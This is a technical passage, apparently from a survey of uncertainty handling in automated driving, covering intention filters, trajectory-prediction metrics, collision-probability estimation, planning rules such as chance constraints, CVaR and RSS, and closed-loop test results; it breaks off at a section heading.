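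Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, estimate whether a driver will keep the lane, change left or change right within the next few seconds. Their filter updates the probability of each intention I at time t from the latest observation O:

$$P(I_t \mid O_{1:t}) \propto P(O_t \mid I_t) \sum_{I_{t-1}} P(I_t \mid I_{t-1})\,P(I_{t-1} \mid O_{1:t-1})$$

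The sum allows for drivers who change their minds. The factor in front measures how well each intention explains what the car has just observed. Rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a driver has a 3% chance of intending to change lanes. Between updates, 1% of drivers who intended to stay in their lane decide to change, and 10% of those who intended to change decide to stay. The probability becomes 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 3.7%. The vehicle then drifts sideways, which is four times as likely when the driver intends to change lanes as when the driver intends to stay. That raises the probability to 13%, and a second drift at the next update raises it to 37%. A filter that kept only the most likely intention would choose "keeps lane" after each update and lose the accumulated evidence.

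The formula assumes that, once we know the driver's intention, earlier observations add no information about the current one. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only approximately. Their recordings have 25 frames a second, so successive frames are almost identical. If ten frames each favour a lane change by 1.5 to 1, the filter multiplies the odds by 58, although the ten together may contain little more evidence than one. This double counting makes the filter overconfident, which is a good reason to calibrate its output.

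The method was tested on drone recordings of German highways, with two ways of measuring how well an intention explains the observations. One fits a mixture of Gaussians to the observations for each intention. The other uses gradient-boosted trees, a classifier made of many small decision trees, and divides the output for each intention by that intention's frequency in the training data, so that the filter does not count the frequency again at every step.

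With the trees, the filter was about as accurate as a classifier that received a stack of recent frames, but it changed its predicted label about a third less often. Memory also helped in simulated sensor blackouts. When even the target vehicle's own speed and acceleration were missing, the Gaussian version was right about 65% of the time without memory and about 85% with at least 3.2 seconds of it.

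For the probability of any lane change within four seconds, isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.093 to 0.036 for the Gaussian version and from 0.056 to 0.022 for the trees. Beta calibration reduced it to 0.054 and 0.031, respectively. But isotonic regression can output exact zeros, so beta calibration may be the safer choice for rare cut-ins.

These probabilities would need another correction before a car could use them. Each test set had about 480 cases, split equally among keeping the lane, changing left and changing right, so two thirds of the drivers changed lanes. The filter also initially gives each intention a probability of one third. If only 2% of drivers on a real highway change lanes within four seconds, the frequency correction for oversampled hazards reduces a reported 50% probability of a lane change to about 1%.

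### Keeping only the likeliest futures

A predictor that starts with good class and intention probabilities can still lose a small risk when it shortens its list of distinct futures, called modes. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) report in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* that benchmarks typically require six trajectories per road user, and that many predictors for the Waymo benchmark produce 64 candidates and then delete those too close to a better one. *Trajectory Mamba* (2025) describes a simpler rule that keeps the K most probable candidates.

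Keeping only the six most probable trajectories can remove a whole behaviour from the prediction. Suppose a predictor lists an oncoming car going straight on at six different speeds, with probabilities of 30%, 22%, 16%, 12%, 9% and 8%, and turning across our path with a probability of 3%. The turn ranks seventh and is dropped, even though the six remaining trajectories would all lead the planner to much the same decision.

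Deleting near-duplicates keeps the turn but can distort its probability. If only the 30% path and the 3% turn remain and the software rescales them to add up to 100%, the turn's probability rises to 9%. Developers should group the candidates by behaviour and add up the probabilities in each group before shortening the list, which gives 97% and 3%. They should also log how much probability the shortened list leaves out.

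### Mode collapse

A trajectory predictor can omit unlikely behaviour entirely. This happens in mode collapse, when the predictor outputs only the most common behaviour or merges two behaviours into one that makes no sense. *JAM* (2025) gives examples with sharp left turns, which were rare in its data. A predictor without behaviour categories missed these turns, while versions made to cover each type of manoeuvre predicted them better.

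Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, measured mode collapse for pairs of vehicles whose paths cross, where it matters which goes first. At each time step, they simulated one vehicle speeding up and the other slowing down, then the reverse, within the limits of comfortable driving. An order was feasible if the simulated vehicles did not collide. They counted a collapse whenever a feasible order was missing from all the predictions.

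AgentFormer, a predictor that outputs five joint futures, left out a feasible order in 69.8% of the time steps when predicting six seconds ahead. This is not an error rate, because a feasible order can be extremely unlikely. More seriously, the order that actually occurred was missing in 10.7% of the time steps, and a planner that relied on the five futures would have given it a probability of zero. For about 5% of the pairs, the order that occurred was still missing just before it became inevitable.

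AgentFormer's most likely future had the right order 74.0% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a rule that assumed both vehicles would keep their speed and heading. However, the nuScenes validation set contained only 41 such pairs, and time steps from the same pair are not independent. Five joint futures also can't cover every combination in a busy scene. Even an artificial predictor given the vehicles' true paths but not their speeds missed a feasible order in 18.6% of the time steps.

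### Scores that ignore the probabilities

The usual benchmark scores do little to discourage these errors. The best known, minADE, measures the average distance between the actual path and the closest of K predicted paths. *Recover to Predict* (2026) gives a definition equivalent to

$$\text{minADE}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{k\le K}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_{i,k,t}-y_{i,t}\rVert$$

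for N road users and T time steps, where ŷ is a predicted position and y the actual one. A related score, minFDE, uses only the final position. Neither formula contains the predicted probabilities. If two predictors list the same paths, but one gives a turn 3% and the other 0.001%, they get identical scores.

Knoche and colleagues point out that such scores reward placing several trajectories close together around the main behaviour. Suppose a predictor can add only one more trajectory to its list. A second straight path at a different speed would reduce the error from 1.5 m to 1 m whenever the other car goes straight. A turn would reduce it from 15 m to 1.5 m whenever the car turns. If the chance of a turn is 3%, the predictor scores better by leaving the turn out, because the extra straight path reduces the average error by 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.49 m, while the turn reduces it by only 0.03 × 13.5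 = 0.41 m.

The Argoverse 2 benchmark uses a version of minFDE that adds a penalty of (1 − π)², where π is the probability assigned to the closest path. This resembles the Brier score but leaves out the probabilities of the other paths, and with three or more modes it is no longer a proper scoring rule. If three modes have true probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, reporting them accurately gives an average penalty of 0.098. Reporting 92.8%, 7.2% and 0% lowers it to 0.095, so a predictor scores better by ruling out the rarest mode.

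Weighting each path's error by its probability is no better, because it favours a hard classification. Suppose a path is off by 1 m if it predicts the right behaviour and by 10 m otherwise. If there is a 97% chance of going straight and a 3% chance of turning, reporting those probabilities gives an average weighted error of 1.52 m, while reporting 100% for going straight gives 1.27 m.

Waymo's benchmark ranks predictors by mean average precision (mAP) or a close variant, which uses the predicted confidences. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) relies mainly on mAP to assess calibration, but mAP depends only on the order of the confidences. Squaring all of them would turn 3% into 0.09% and leave the score unchanged, so a high mAP is not evidence that the probabilities are calibrated.

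Log loss avoids these problems because it uses the probability that the predictor gave to the path actually taken. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes it as measuring the quality of the predicted distribution. In the comparison of 3% with 0.001%, the second predictor's log loss would be 8.0 higher for every actual turn, if the predicted paths were otherwise the same.

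### Training for probabilities

Developers can also train predictors on log loss. *DD-MDN* (2026) does this for pedestrians, on the grounds that training with a strictly proper score helps the network learn how uncertain it should be. Many vehicle predictors instead use winner-takes-all training, which adjusts only the predicted trajectory closest to the actual one and so resembles minFDE.

Knoche and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Waymo data with a predictor called DONUT. They estimated a full distribution over each road user's final position, then used a separate program to choose the six trajectories that should score best if the distribution was right. Choosing trajectories this way reduced the minFDE from 1.22 m to 1.02 m with log-loss training, but increased it from 1.05 m to 1.08 m with winner-takes-all training. The increase suggests that the distribution predicted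 after winner-takes-all training did not match what road users did.

The same experiments show how much a benchmark score depends on which trajectories the developer reports. When Knoche and colleagues chose six trajectories to suit the mAP variant, their final network scored 0.50 on it and had a minFDE of 1.33 m. When they chose six to suit the distance metric instead, the same network's mAP score fell to 0.16 and its minFDE improved to 1.03 m. A planner can use the full distribution, rather than either list, to calculate the risk of each candidate manoeuvre.

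The log-loss version that did best has a disadvantage for this purpose because it fits a separate mixture at each time step, which weakens the connection between an object's position now and its position a second later. The successful results come only from Waymo's data, and in early tests on Argoverse 2 this version tended to overfit.

According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), researchers usually generate several futures with likelihoods, or mode probabilities, but rarely check whether those likelihoods match what happens. *Heteroscedastic Diffusion for Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling* (2026) still called the estimation of mode probabilities "relatively unexplored".

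*Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. Its network outputs an amount of evidence for each mode, like the evidential classifiers described earlier. On the Argoverse 1 dataset, this reduced the ECE of the mode probabilities to 0.00, from 0.05 for a version of the network without evidential outputs. The minADE barely changed, from 0.61 m to 0.60 m, as expected, since it ignores probabilities. The probability-weighted error rose from 1.88 m to 1.94 m, even though the probabilities were better calibrated.

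An ECE reported as 0.00 could be almost 0.005 before rounding, about nine times the break-even probability in the turning example. Testing calibration on individual modes is also awkward, because two nearly identical straight paths may split the probability between them, and which one is closer to the path actually taken makes little difference to planning.

It is more useful to test predictions of whether the other vehicle will enter the car's intended path. For each encounter, the developer adds up the probabilities of all the predicted futures in which it does, without discarding any first, and compares the total with what happened. Grouping these totals on a logarithmic scale can then show whether vehicles given a 0.03% probability of entering the path do so in about 0.03% of encounters.

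## Computing a collision probability and planning with it

The planner needs the probability of a collision for every path the car could take. A rough approximation can make that probability a hundred times too small even when the classifier and predictor are right. If the calculation is accurate, the planning rule may still treat the result as zero.

### Overlap at a single moment

Two vehicles collide when their outlines overlap. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, describe the other vehicle by its position and heading, y. Let A be the set of all values of y at which the outlines overlap, and p(y) the probability density that the predictor supplies. The collision probability at that moment is

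$$P = \int_A p(y)\,dy$$

If the predictor lists several modes, we calculate this integral for each mode, multiply it by the mode's probability and add up the results.

Exact formulas for this integral rarely exist, so planners simplify the shapes. They often use circles, because two circles overlap whenever their centres are closer than the sum of their radii. A single circle around a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide is 4.9 m across, so a planner may count a car passing safely in the next lane as a collision. Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each car with a row of circles instead. Three circles, each 2.5 m across, are enough for a car of this size.

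The following example compares the main ways of calculating the integral. The car and another vehicle are each represented by a circle with a radius of 1 m, and their predicted centres are 5 m apart. The other vehicle's position has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction. The circles overlap if their centres are within 2 m of each other, which has a probability of 0.080%. In the turning example, slowing is better than carrying on once the collision probability exceeds about 0.011%, so the car should slow here if the outcomes are weighted the same way.

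| Method | Result (exact value 0.080%) |
|---|---|
| Density at the centre of the overlap area, times the area | 0.00075% |
| Highest density in the overlap area, times the area | 2.2% |
| Numerical integration | 0.080% |
| 10,000 random samples | 0.03% to 0.14% in 97% of runs |
| 1,000 random samples | Zero in 45% of runs |

The first method is a closed-form shortcut, a single formula that needs no repeated calculation. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, warn that it may underestimate the true probability. Here its result is 107 times too low, and the car would carry on. The density is nearly 3,000 times higher at the near edge of the overlap area than at the centre, and the shortcut ignores this difference. The second method uses the highest density, so it can never underestimate the risk, but here its result is 28 times too high.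 A planner that used it would often slow for harmless traffic.

Numerical integration divides the area into small pieces and adds up their probabilities. In *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations*, Tolksdorf, Birkner and colleagues (2024) solved the integral exactly in one direction and numerically in the other. For two circles, this took 0.17 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 56.3 milliseconds for 10,000 random samples. They set both methods to a precision of three digits. If that means three decimal places, it is too coarse to distinguish 0.05% from zero, so a planner that depends on such small values would need a stricter and probably slower setting.

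Random sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method, draws possible positions from the prediction and counts how many overlap the car. It works for any shape and any distribution, but it measures small risks poorly. If the true risk is 0.0005, an estimate from 1,000 samples is zero 61% of the time (0.9995^1,000). In the other 39% of runs, the estimate is at least 0.001, twice the true value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 200,000 samples.

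These fluctuations can also disrupt planning. In their 2025 paper, Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated the same overtaking manoeuvre eight times with 1,000 samples per estimate. The car took a different path each time, and in four runs the planner eventually could not find a plan that met its limits. With three circles per car and numerical integration, the car repeated the same path exactly and the planner always found a valid plan. Using 10,000 samples made the estimates much steadier but took about 23 times as long as the three-circle method.

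Tolksdorf and colleagues prove that using their circles never understates the risk, because the circles cover each car completely. The proof applies to the shapes but not to the numerical integration. Their speed test used a grid of 20 distances by 20 directions, so at a distance of 5.5 m, grid points in neighbouring directions are more than 1.5 m apart. If the car can locate the other vehicle to within 10 cm, nearly all the probability could lie between grid points. Developers should check such a method against a much finer grid, especially when the uncertainty is small.

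A planner also needs many of these probabilities in every planning cycle. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) gives the example of 400 candidate paths with 20 time steps each, which require 8,000 collision probabilities per cycle. At 0.17 milliseconds each, calculating them one after another would take 1.4 seconds. The paper's method instead draws sample positions from the area where a collision could happen, averages the predicted density there, and evaluates many paths in parallel. In the two-circle example, 1,000 positions spread evenly over the overlap area give a standard error of about 10%, compared with 112% for 1,000 ordinary samples.

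This is a form of importance sampling, which *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) recommends for estimating how often aircraft nearly collide. In tests of the robot planner, the estimated probability was wrongly below the safety threshold less than 2% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how large the missed risks were.

### From moments to a whole path

A collision probability for each moment doesn't determine the probability for the whole path. Suppose the probability is 1% at each of 40 time steps. If the steps were independent, the total would be

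$$P = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{40}(1-p_i) = 1-0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

But the steps are usually related, and the total can be anything from 1% to 40%. It is 1% if the same possible futures lead to an overlap at every step, and 40% if each step involves different ones.

Paiola and colleagues illustrate the extremes with two obstacles. Rocks that fall at random on a mine road pose a new danger at every moment, so it is fair to assume independence. A pillar whose exact position is unknown is either in the robot's way or not, and checking the same spot again adds no risk. An oncoming car's decision to turn is more like the pillar than the rocks. If the car has a 3% chance of turning and a turn would cause an overlap at ten successive steps, the collision probability is 3%, but treating the steps as independent gives 26%.

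The result of the independence formula also depends on how finely the software divides time. If we divide the same period into 400 steps, each with a 1% collision probability, the result rises from 33% to 98%, although nothing on the road has changed.

Adding up the collision probabilities at all the steps gives an upper limit on the risk at those steps, but it can miss a collision between two widely spaced steps. With closely spaced steps, the sum can exceed 100%. Paiola and colleagues compared several methods in 30 simple cases. The largest errors were 28 percentage points for a sum over 50 points, 78 for a method that treated the squares of a map as independent, and 29 for their own method, which uses a single integral along the path. When they used it to plan paths with a 20% risk limit, it always underestimated the risk, and some of the paths exceeded the limit.

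The most direct solution is to sample complete trajectories. The planner draws a possible trajectory for the other vehicle, follows it from start to finish, and counts one collision if the two vehicles' outlines overlap at any time. This handles the dependence between time steps correctly, but *Fast Collision Probability Estimation Based on Finite-Dimensional Monte Carlo Method* (2020) notes that the computing time grows with the number of trajectories multiplied by the number of time points. The planner should sample each mode separately and weight the results by the modes' probabilities to avoid missing rare manoeuvres.

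### Continuous time

Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, point out that the probability that two vehicles overlap at a given instant does not give the probability that they will collide within a period such as the next three seconds. Integrating the overlap probability over time gives a quantity in seconds rather than a probability. The overlap probability also includes futures in which the vehicles have already collided and still overlap, so it can peak after the moment when braking would have helped.

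They calculate instead how often the other vehicle would enter our car's outline. In a simplified form, the rate is

$$r(t) = \int_0^\infty v\,p_t(\text{edge},v)\,dv$$

where p_t(edge, v) is the probability density for the other vehicle being at the edge of the outline and moving inwards at speed v. For example, a density of 0.02 per metre at 5 m/s gives a rate of 0.1 per second. If that rate lasts for 0.2 seconds, it contributes 2%. The integral of the rate over three seconds is an upper limit on the collision probability, because a vehicle that enters the outline, leaves and enters again counts twice. In simulations with three million trajectories per scenario, the limit was often close to the actual probability.

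A more recent method comes from car racing. Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, first estimate the overlap probability P(t) at 24 moments by numerical integration. They then treat collisions as events that occur at a changing rate, and calculate

$$P_{\text{total}} = 1-\exp\left(-\int_0^T \frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)}\,dt\right)$$

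In a test on 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One video game, the method's average error was 0.065, compared with 0.450 for a method that treated time steps as independent. Each estimate took one millisecond.

The formula has the kind of weakness that Altendorfer and Wilkmann describe, because P(t)/(1 − P(t)) is not a rate per second. An overlap probability of 1% that lasts two seconds gives a total of 2.0% if we measure time in seconds, but 18% in tenths of a second. Using seconds amounts to assuming that a typical overlap would last about one second. This may suit racing cars that are overtaking, but it would understate the risk from a vehicle that crosses the path faster.

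The experiment also can't establish how well the method measures small risks. Weiss and Behl compared their estimates with 2,000 sampled trajectories. If the true risk were 0.05%, that many samples would contain no collisions 37% of the time. An average error of 0.065 is also about 600 times the collision probability at which our car should slow.

### How bad the collision would be

The expected-cost rule also needs an estimate of the harm, which depends on speed and on where the vehicles hit each other. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as expected severity:

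$$R = \int_{\text{collisions}} s(z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

Here z contains the vehicles' relative position, headings and speeds, and s(z) is the severity of the resulting collision. If each car is represented by a front, middle and rear circle, the planner can assign a severity to each pair of circles that might collide. In the paper's example, a front hitting the middle of a car gets a weight of 20, two fronts get 5, and most other combinations get 1. A side impact at 50 km/h had a maximum risk of 1.21 × 10⁵ at the driver's door and 0.69 × 10⁵ near the rear. Calculating the risk took 0.43 milliseconds, 0.008 milliseconds more than calculating the collision probability alone.

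The severity formula needs more work before a planner could rely on it. It uses the sum of the squared speeds for head-on collisions and the difference between those squares for rear-end collisions. The energy available to crush two cars actually depends on the square of their relative speed. When two cars meet head-on at 10 m/s each, the formula gives half the correct energy. When a car at 15 m/s hits one ahead travelling at 10 m/s, it gives five times the correct energy. The formula also multiplies the severity by m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the masses. That factor is about a tenth as large for a 1,500 kg car and a 75 kg pedestrian as for two 1,500 kg cars. Without a large correction in the weights, the planner would treat hitting a pedestrian as a minor collision.

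Tolksdorf and colleagues present these severities only as an example, and their method accepts others. For driving, the severity should be based on the probability of death or serious injury at each impact speed. The planner would then also account for the benefit of braking when a collision is unavoidable, which Uber's software in Tempe did not do.

The way a planner combines risks can cause further errors. The planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues used to study whose risk to count divides the total risk by the number of other road users. If nine harmless parked cars come into view beside one dangerous car, the dangerous car's contribution falls to a tenth of what it was. A planner that weighs this average against a fixed penalty for delay would become less cautious because of vehicles that have no effect on the danger.

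### One small risk under four planning rules

The turning example shows how much the planning rule matters. With the same probabilities and costs as before, our car has a 0.6% chance of a collision if it carries on and a 0.03% chance if it slows.

| Planning rule | Carrying on | Slowing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 60 | 4 | Slow |
| Collision probability of at most 5% | 0.6%, allowed | 0.03%, allowed | Carry on |
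| Lowest average cost in the worst 5% of outcomes | 1,200 | 61 | Slow |

#### Chance constraints

The second rule is a chance constraint. The planner rejects every plan whose collision probability exceeds a limit, then chooses the fastest or most comfortable of the rest. Tolksdorf and colleagues describe this as common practice. Its advantages are that nobody has to decide how much delay would be as bad as a collision, a regulator can easily state and check the limit, and the planner cannot accept a very high risk to avoid a very long delay.

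But below the limit, the planner ignores the risk. Even if every turn led to a collision, so that carrying on had a 3% chance of a crash, a planner with a 5% limit would carry on, just as it would at 0% or 4.9%. The limit therefore brings back a hard classification after every earlier component has preserved the probability. The rule also treats a scrape at walking speed and a fatal impact alike, unless the developer sets separate limits for them.

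Researchers often set high limits on collision probability. In their overtaking simulations, Tolksdorf and colleagues allowed 20% at each of ten predicted steps. If the steps were independent, a plan could have an 89% chance of a collision and still satisfy every limit. The researchers used this limit to demonstrate an algorithm and did not propose it for real cars. An auditor should still ask whether a limit applies to a step, a plan or an hour of driving.

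A very low limit causes a different problem. A limit of 0.01% forbids both carrying on and slowing gently, so the planner has to find a safer plan, such as stopping. If there is none, the rule does not rank the forbidden plans.

Software that helps people make decisions can also discard low probabilities. In *LAVQA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a system in which a remote operator advises an automated car and sees a map of collision risks that accounts for the delay before the operator's answer takes effect. When the software computes the map, it considers only the nearest moving obstacle and uses a safety threshold to leave out low-probability regions, so the operator can't weigh the small risks in those regions.

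A chance constraint works better as an upper limit on risk, used together with the expected-cost rule. The planner first rejects plans whose risk exceeds the limit, then includes the risk of each remaining plan in its cost.

#### Conditional value at risk

The third rule uses conditional value at risk, the measure that Liu and colleagues applied to traffic signs. It is the average cost in the worst share α of outcomes. When a plan has only two outcomes, a collision with probability p and cost L or no collision and no cost, the formula is

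$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = L \times \min\left(1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

With α at 5%, carrying on scores 10,000 × 0.006/0.05 = 1,200, and slowing scores 1 + 10,000 × 0.0003/0.05 = 61. The break-even probability of a turn is α/1900, or about 0.003%, which is 20 times lower than under the expected-cost rule. This rule suits an operator who would accept a higher average cost to avoid rare disasters.

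Conditional value at risk differs from value at risk, which is the cost that the worst 5% of outcomes reach or exceed. Carrying on leads to a collision in only 0.6% of outcomes, so its value at risk is zero. A planner that used value at risk would ignore the turn, just as it would with a 5% chance constraint.

Choosing a smaller α doesn't always make the car safer. If α is 0.01%, the worst 0.01% of outcomes are all collisions under both plans. Carrying on then scores 10,000 and slowing 10,001, so the planner carries on. The scores no longer depend on how likely a collision is, only on how bad the worst ones are. In this example, the planner switches from slowing to carrying on once α falls to about 0.03%.

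#### Contingency plans

The three rules above compare fixed plans, but the car can also change its plan as it learns more. A contingency planner chooses a first move, u, and a separate continuation, w_k, for each possible future k:

$$\min_u \left[c(u) + \sum_k p_k \min_{w_k} c_k(u,w_k)\right]$$

The first move has to be the same in every future because the car makes it before it's clear which future will happen. In the earlier example, the first move was easing off for one second.

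The planner must check that the shared first move is short enough to leave every continuation possible when the plans branch. Suppose our car is travelling at 50 km/h and the paths cross 30 m ahead. If it keeps its speed for one second and then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after about 28 m. If it waits 1.5 seconds before braking, it needs about 35 m, and the plan for a turning car no longer works.

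Developers can limit the number of continuations without dropping unlikely futures by combining those that require the same response from our car. For example, all the futures in which the oncoming car goes straight can share one continuation, while the turn has a separate one. Developers can compare the resulting plans using either the expected-cost rule or conditional value at risk.

### Worst-case rules

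Some researchers argue that safety should not depend on small probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed an alternative called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS sets out what an automated car must do to avoid causing a collision, assuming that other road users behave within reasonable limits.

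The best-known rule covers the distance to the car ahead. Suppose the car in front travels at speed v_f and brakes as hard as b_max. Our car travels at v_r and may accelerate at a during its response time ρ, before braking at b_min or harder. The minimum safe distance is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, ρ is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s², the distance is 56.5 m. These values are illustrative. If our car is any closer, it has to respond by braking.

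The argument for RSS starts from the difficulty of measuring how safe an automated car is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving leads to about one death per million hours, and suggest that society would expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving the cars would take about a billion hours, or roughly 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again after changing the software. Simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because developers would have to show that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. But if a car follows RSS, we can prove that it will not cause certain kinds of collision, without knowing how often other drivers brake or turn.

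That is a serious objection to any claim that a planner is safe because it calculates a tiny probability of collision. The rules are also quick to compute, and an auditor can check from a recording whether a car obeyed them.

But the proof depends on assumptions about other people. The leading car must not brake harder than b_max. If b_max is 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance in the example grows from 56.5 m to 61.5 m. Other road users must also respect the right of way, within reason. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that absolute safety is impossible, since a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't protect itself against every movement of its neighbours. They therefore aim only for a car that never causes a collision. RSS also requires the car to avoid a collision that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another.

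In the turning example, our car has the right of way. Under RSS, the situation is safe as long as the oncoming driver can still yield by braking at a reasonable rate. During that time, our car may keep its speed, whether the probability of a turn is 3% or 30%. A planner that minimizes expected cost would slow the car before that time ran out.

Proponents of probabilistic planning argue that the limits in RSS are themselves judgments about probability. Setting b_max at 8 m/s², for example, assumes that harder braking is rare enough to ignore. Raising every limit until nothing is ignored would bring back the freezing robot problem.

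Their strongest reply is that RSS needs a list of objects to keep its distance from, so the perception software must either include or leave out a shape with a 3% chance of being a pedestrian. If the software leaves it out, the car can obey every rule and still hit a person. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that sensing errors need statistical testing, and propose to make this manageable by combining sensing systems whose errors are nearly independent. Gottschalk and colleagues found correlated errors in image classifiers, which suggests that such independence may be hard to achieve.

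The measurement problem is also smaller for individual decisions, because a developer can use thousands of encounters to test a turn's collision probability against its break-even value. This does not prove that the whole car is safe enough, so it answers only part of the RSS argument.

A planner can combine the two approaches by using worst-case rules to reject any plan that leaves too little room to stop, then using probabilities to choose among the plans that remain. The probability-weighted planner that Phiquepal and Toussaint tested in simulation worked in much this way. An underestimated probability then can't lead the planner to accept less than the minimum distance, and a 3% chance of a turn can still make the car slow before the rules require it.

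## What closed-loop tests found

In a closed-loop test, each action the planner takes changes what the car or robot encounters next, so the test measures the consequences of acting on the planner's probabilities. Two experiments from 2026 tested the effect of uncertainty estimates this way, one with a simulated car and one with a simulated robot among pedestrians. Both showed large effects, but neither isolated their cause.

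### One planner with three predictors

Shah and colleagues connected the same planner to three predictors in turn. HAICU, unlike Trajectron++, can use all of an object's class probabilities. The third assumes that every road user keeps its current velocity, with a standard deviation of 14 cm at every future moment.

The test ran in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, and the other vehicles reacted to the car. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines measures such as progress, comfort and time to collision (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, *Closing the Loop*, 2025). A scenario scores 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the driveable area.

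| Measure | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, predicting 3 s ahead | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Score, predicting 8 s ahead | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Progress compared with the human driver, 8 s | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision, 8 s | 2.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.7 s |
| Error of the closest of five paths, 8 s | 5.70 m | 4.71 m | 3.87 m |
| Log loss of the predictions, 8 s | 1.95 | 3.29 | 1,720 |
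| ECE of the predictions, 8 s | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The scores have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. HAICU's lead of 0.24 over Trajectron++ at 8 seconds is more than three times the standard error of the difference. Its lead at 3 seconds and its lead over constant velocity at 8 seconds are only slightly larger than their standard errors. The clearest result is therefore that Trajectron++ did badly at 8 seconds.

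### Did class probabilities make the difference?

Shah and colleagues conclude that passing on class uncertainty helped the planner handle complex scenarios. But nuPlan provides no class probabilities, so HAICU had no class uncertainty to use in the driving test. HAICU also differs from Trajectron++ in other ways, and it had already beaten Trajectron++ on the Lyft data, which contain almost no class uncertainty.

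The HAICU paper also describes the model's predictions as better calibrated, but its ECE was no better than that of Trajectron++. At 3 seconds, HAICU scored 0.19 and Trajectron++ 0.17, and at 8 seconds both scored 0.13. HAICU did have lower log loss and entropy, but an overconfident predictor would also have low entropy.

Shah and colleagues argue that log loss and entropy indicate planning performance better than distance error does. However, neither those measures nor distance error ranks the three predictors in the same order as their planning scores at 8 seconds. The constant-velocity predictor had by far the worst log loss but still scored well above Trajectron++.

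Trajectron++'s wider predictions might explain part of the gap. At 8 seconds, the average entropy was 4.61 for Trajectron++ and 2.74 for HAICU. For bell-shaped distributions, a difference of 1.87 means the uncertain region is typically e^1.87, or 6.5, times as large. A planner that must stay outside such regions has much less road to use, which would fit the poor progress with Trajectron++.

Shah and colleagues multiplied the predicted covariances, which describe the size and shape of the uncertain regions, by factors from 1/4 to 5.

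| Factor | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU score | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Trajectron++ score | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Shrinking the Trajectron++ regions to a quarter of their area raised its score by only 0.02, so width is not the whole explanation. The score for Trajectron++ falls almost steadily as the uncertainty grows, much as HAICU's does, although Shah and colleagues call the response of Trajectron++ erratic.

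They infer that HAICU was underconfident because its score rose from 0.73 with unscaled covariances to a best of 0.77 when the covariances were scaled by 1/3. This evidence is weak, since the gain is smaller than the difference between HAICU's two scores in the main comparison, 0.72 and 0.79, both with unscaled covariances.

The planner's own safety margin is another possible explanation. For each predicted future, the planner draws an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and keeps the car far enough away to avoid a collision if the centre is anywhere inside it. This ellipse is larger than necessary, although Shah and colleagues describe it as the smallest region that meets the limit on collision probability. A 95% ellipse extends 2.45 standard deviations from its centre, and a bell-shaped distribution puts only 0.7% of its probability beyond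 a line touching the edge. The planner therefore keeps the collision probability at or below 0.7% when the limit is 5%. Multiplying the covariances by about 0.45 would remove this extra margin, so smaller covariances could improve the score even if the original predictions were perfectly calibrated.

The planner also applies the same distance rule to every future that the predictor lists, so a turn with a 3% probability requires as much room as one with 97%. The probabilities affect only how much the planner weighs, in each future, departures from the route and changes of speed. Because this is a contingency planner, an unlikely turn can influence what the car does now, but only if the predictor lists it.

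In one example, Trajectron++ missed a possible right turn by a vehicle behind the car, while HAICU predicted it and the planner moved to avoid it. This shows the value of including the turn, but it doesn't test whether the turn's probability was right or whether the planner would have responded sensibly to a lower probability.

### A robot with deliberately miscalibrated inputs

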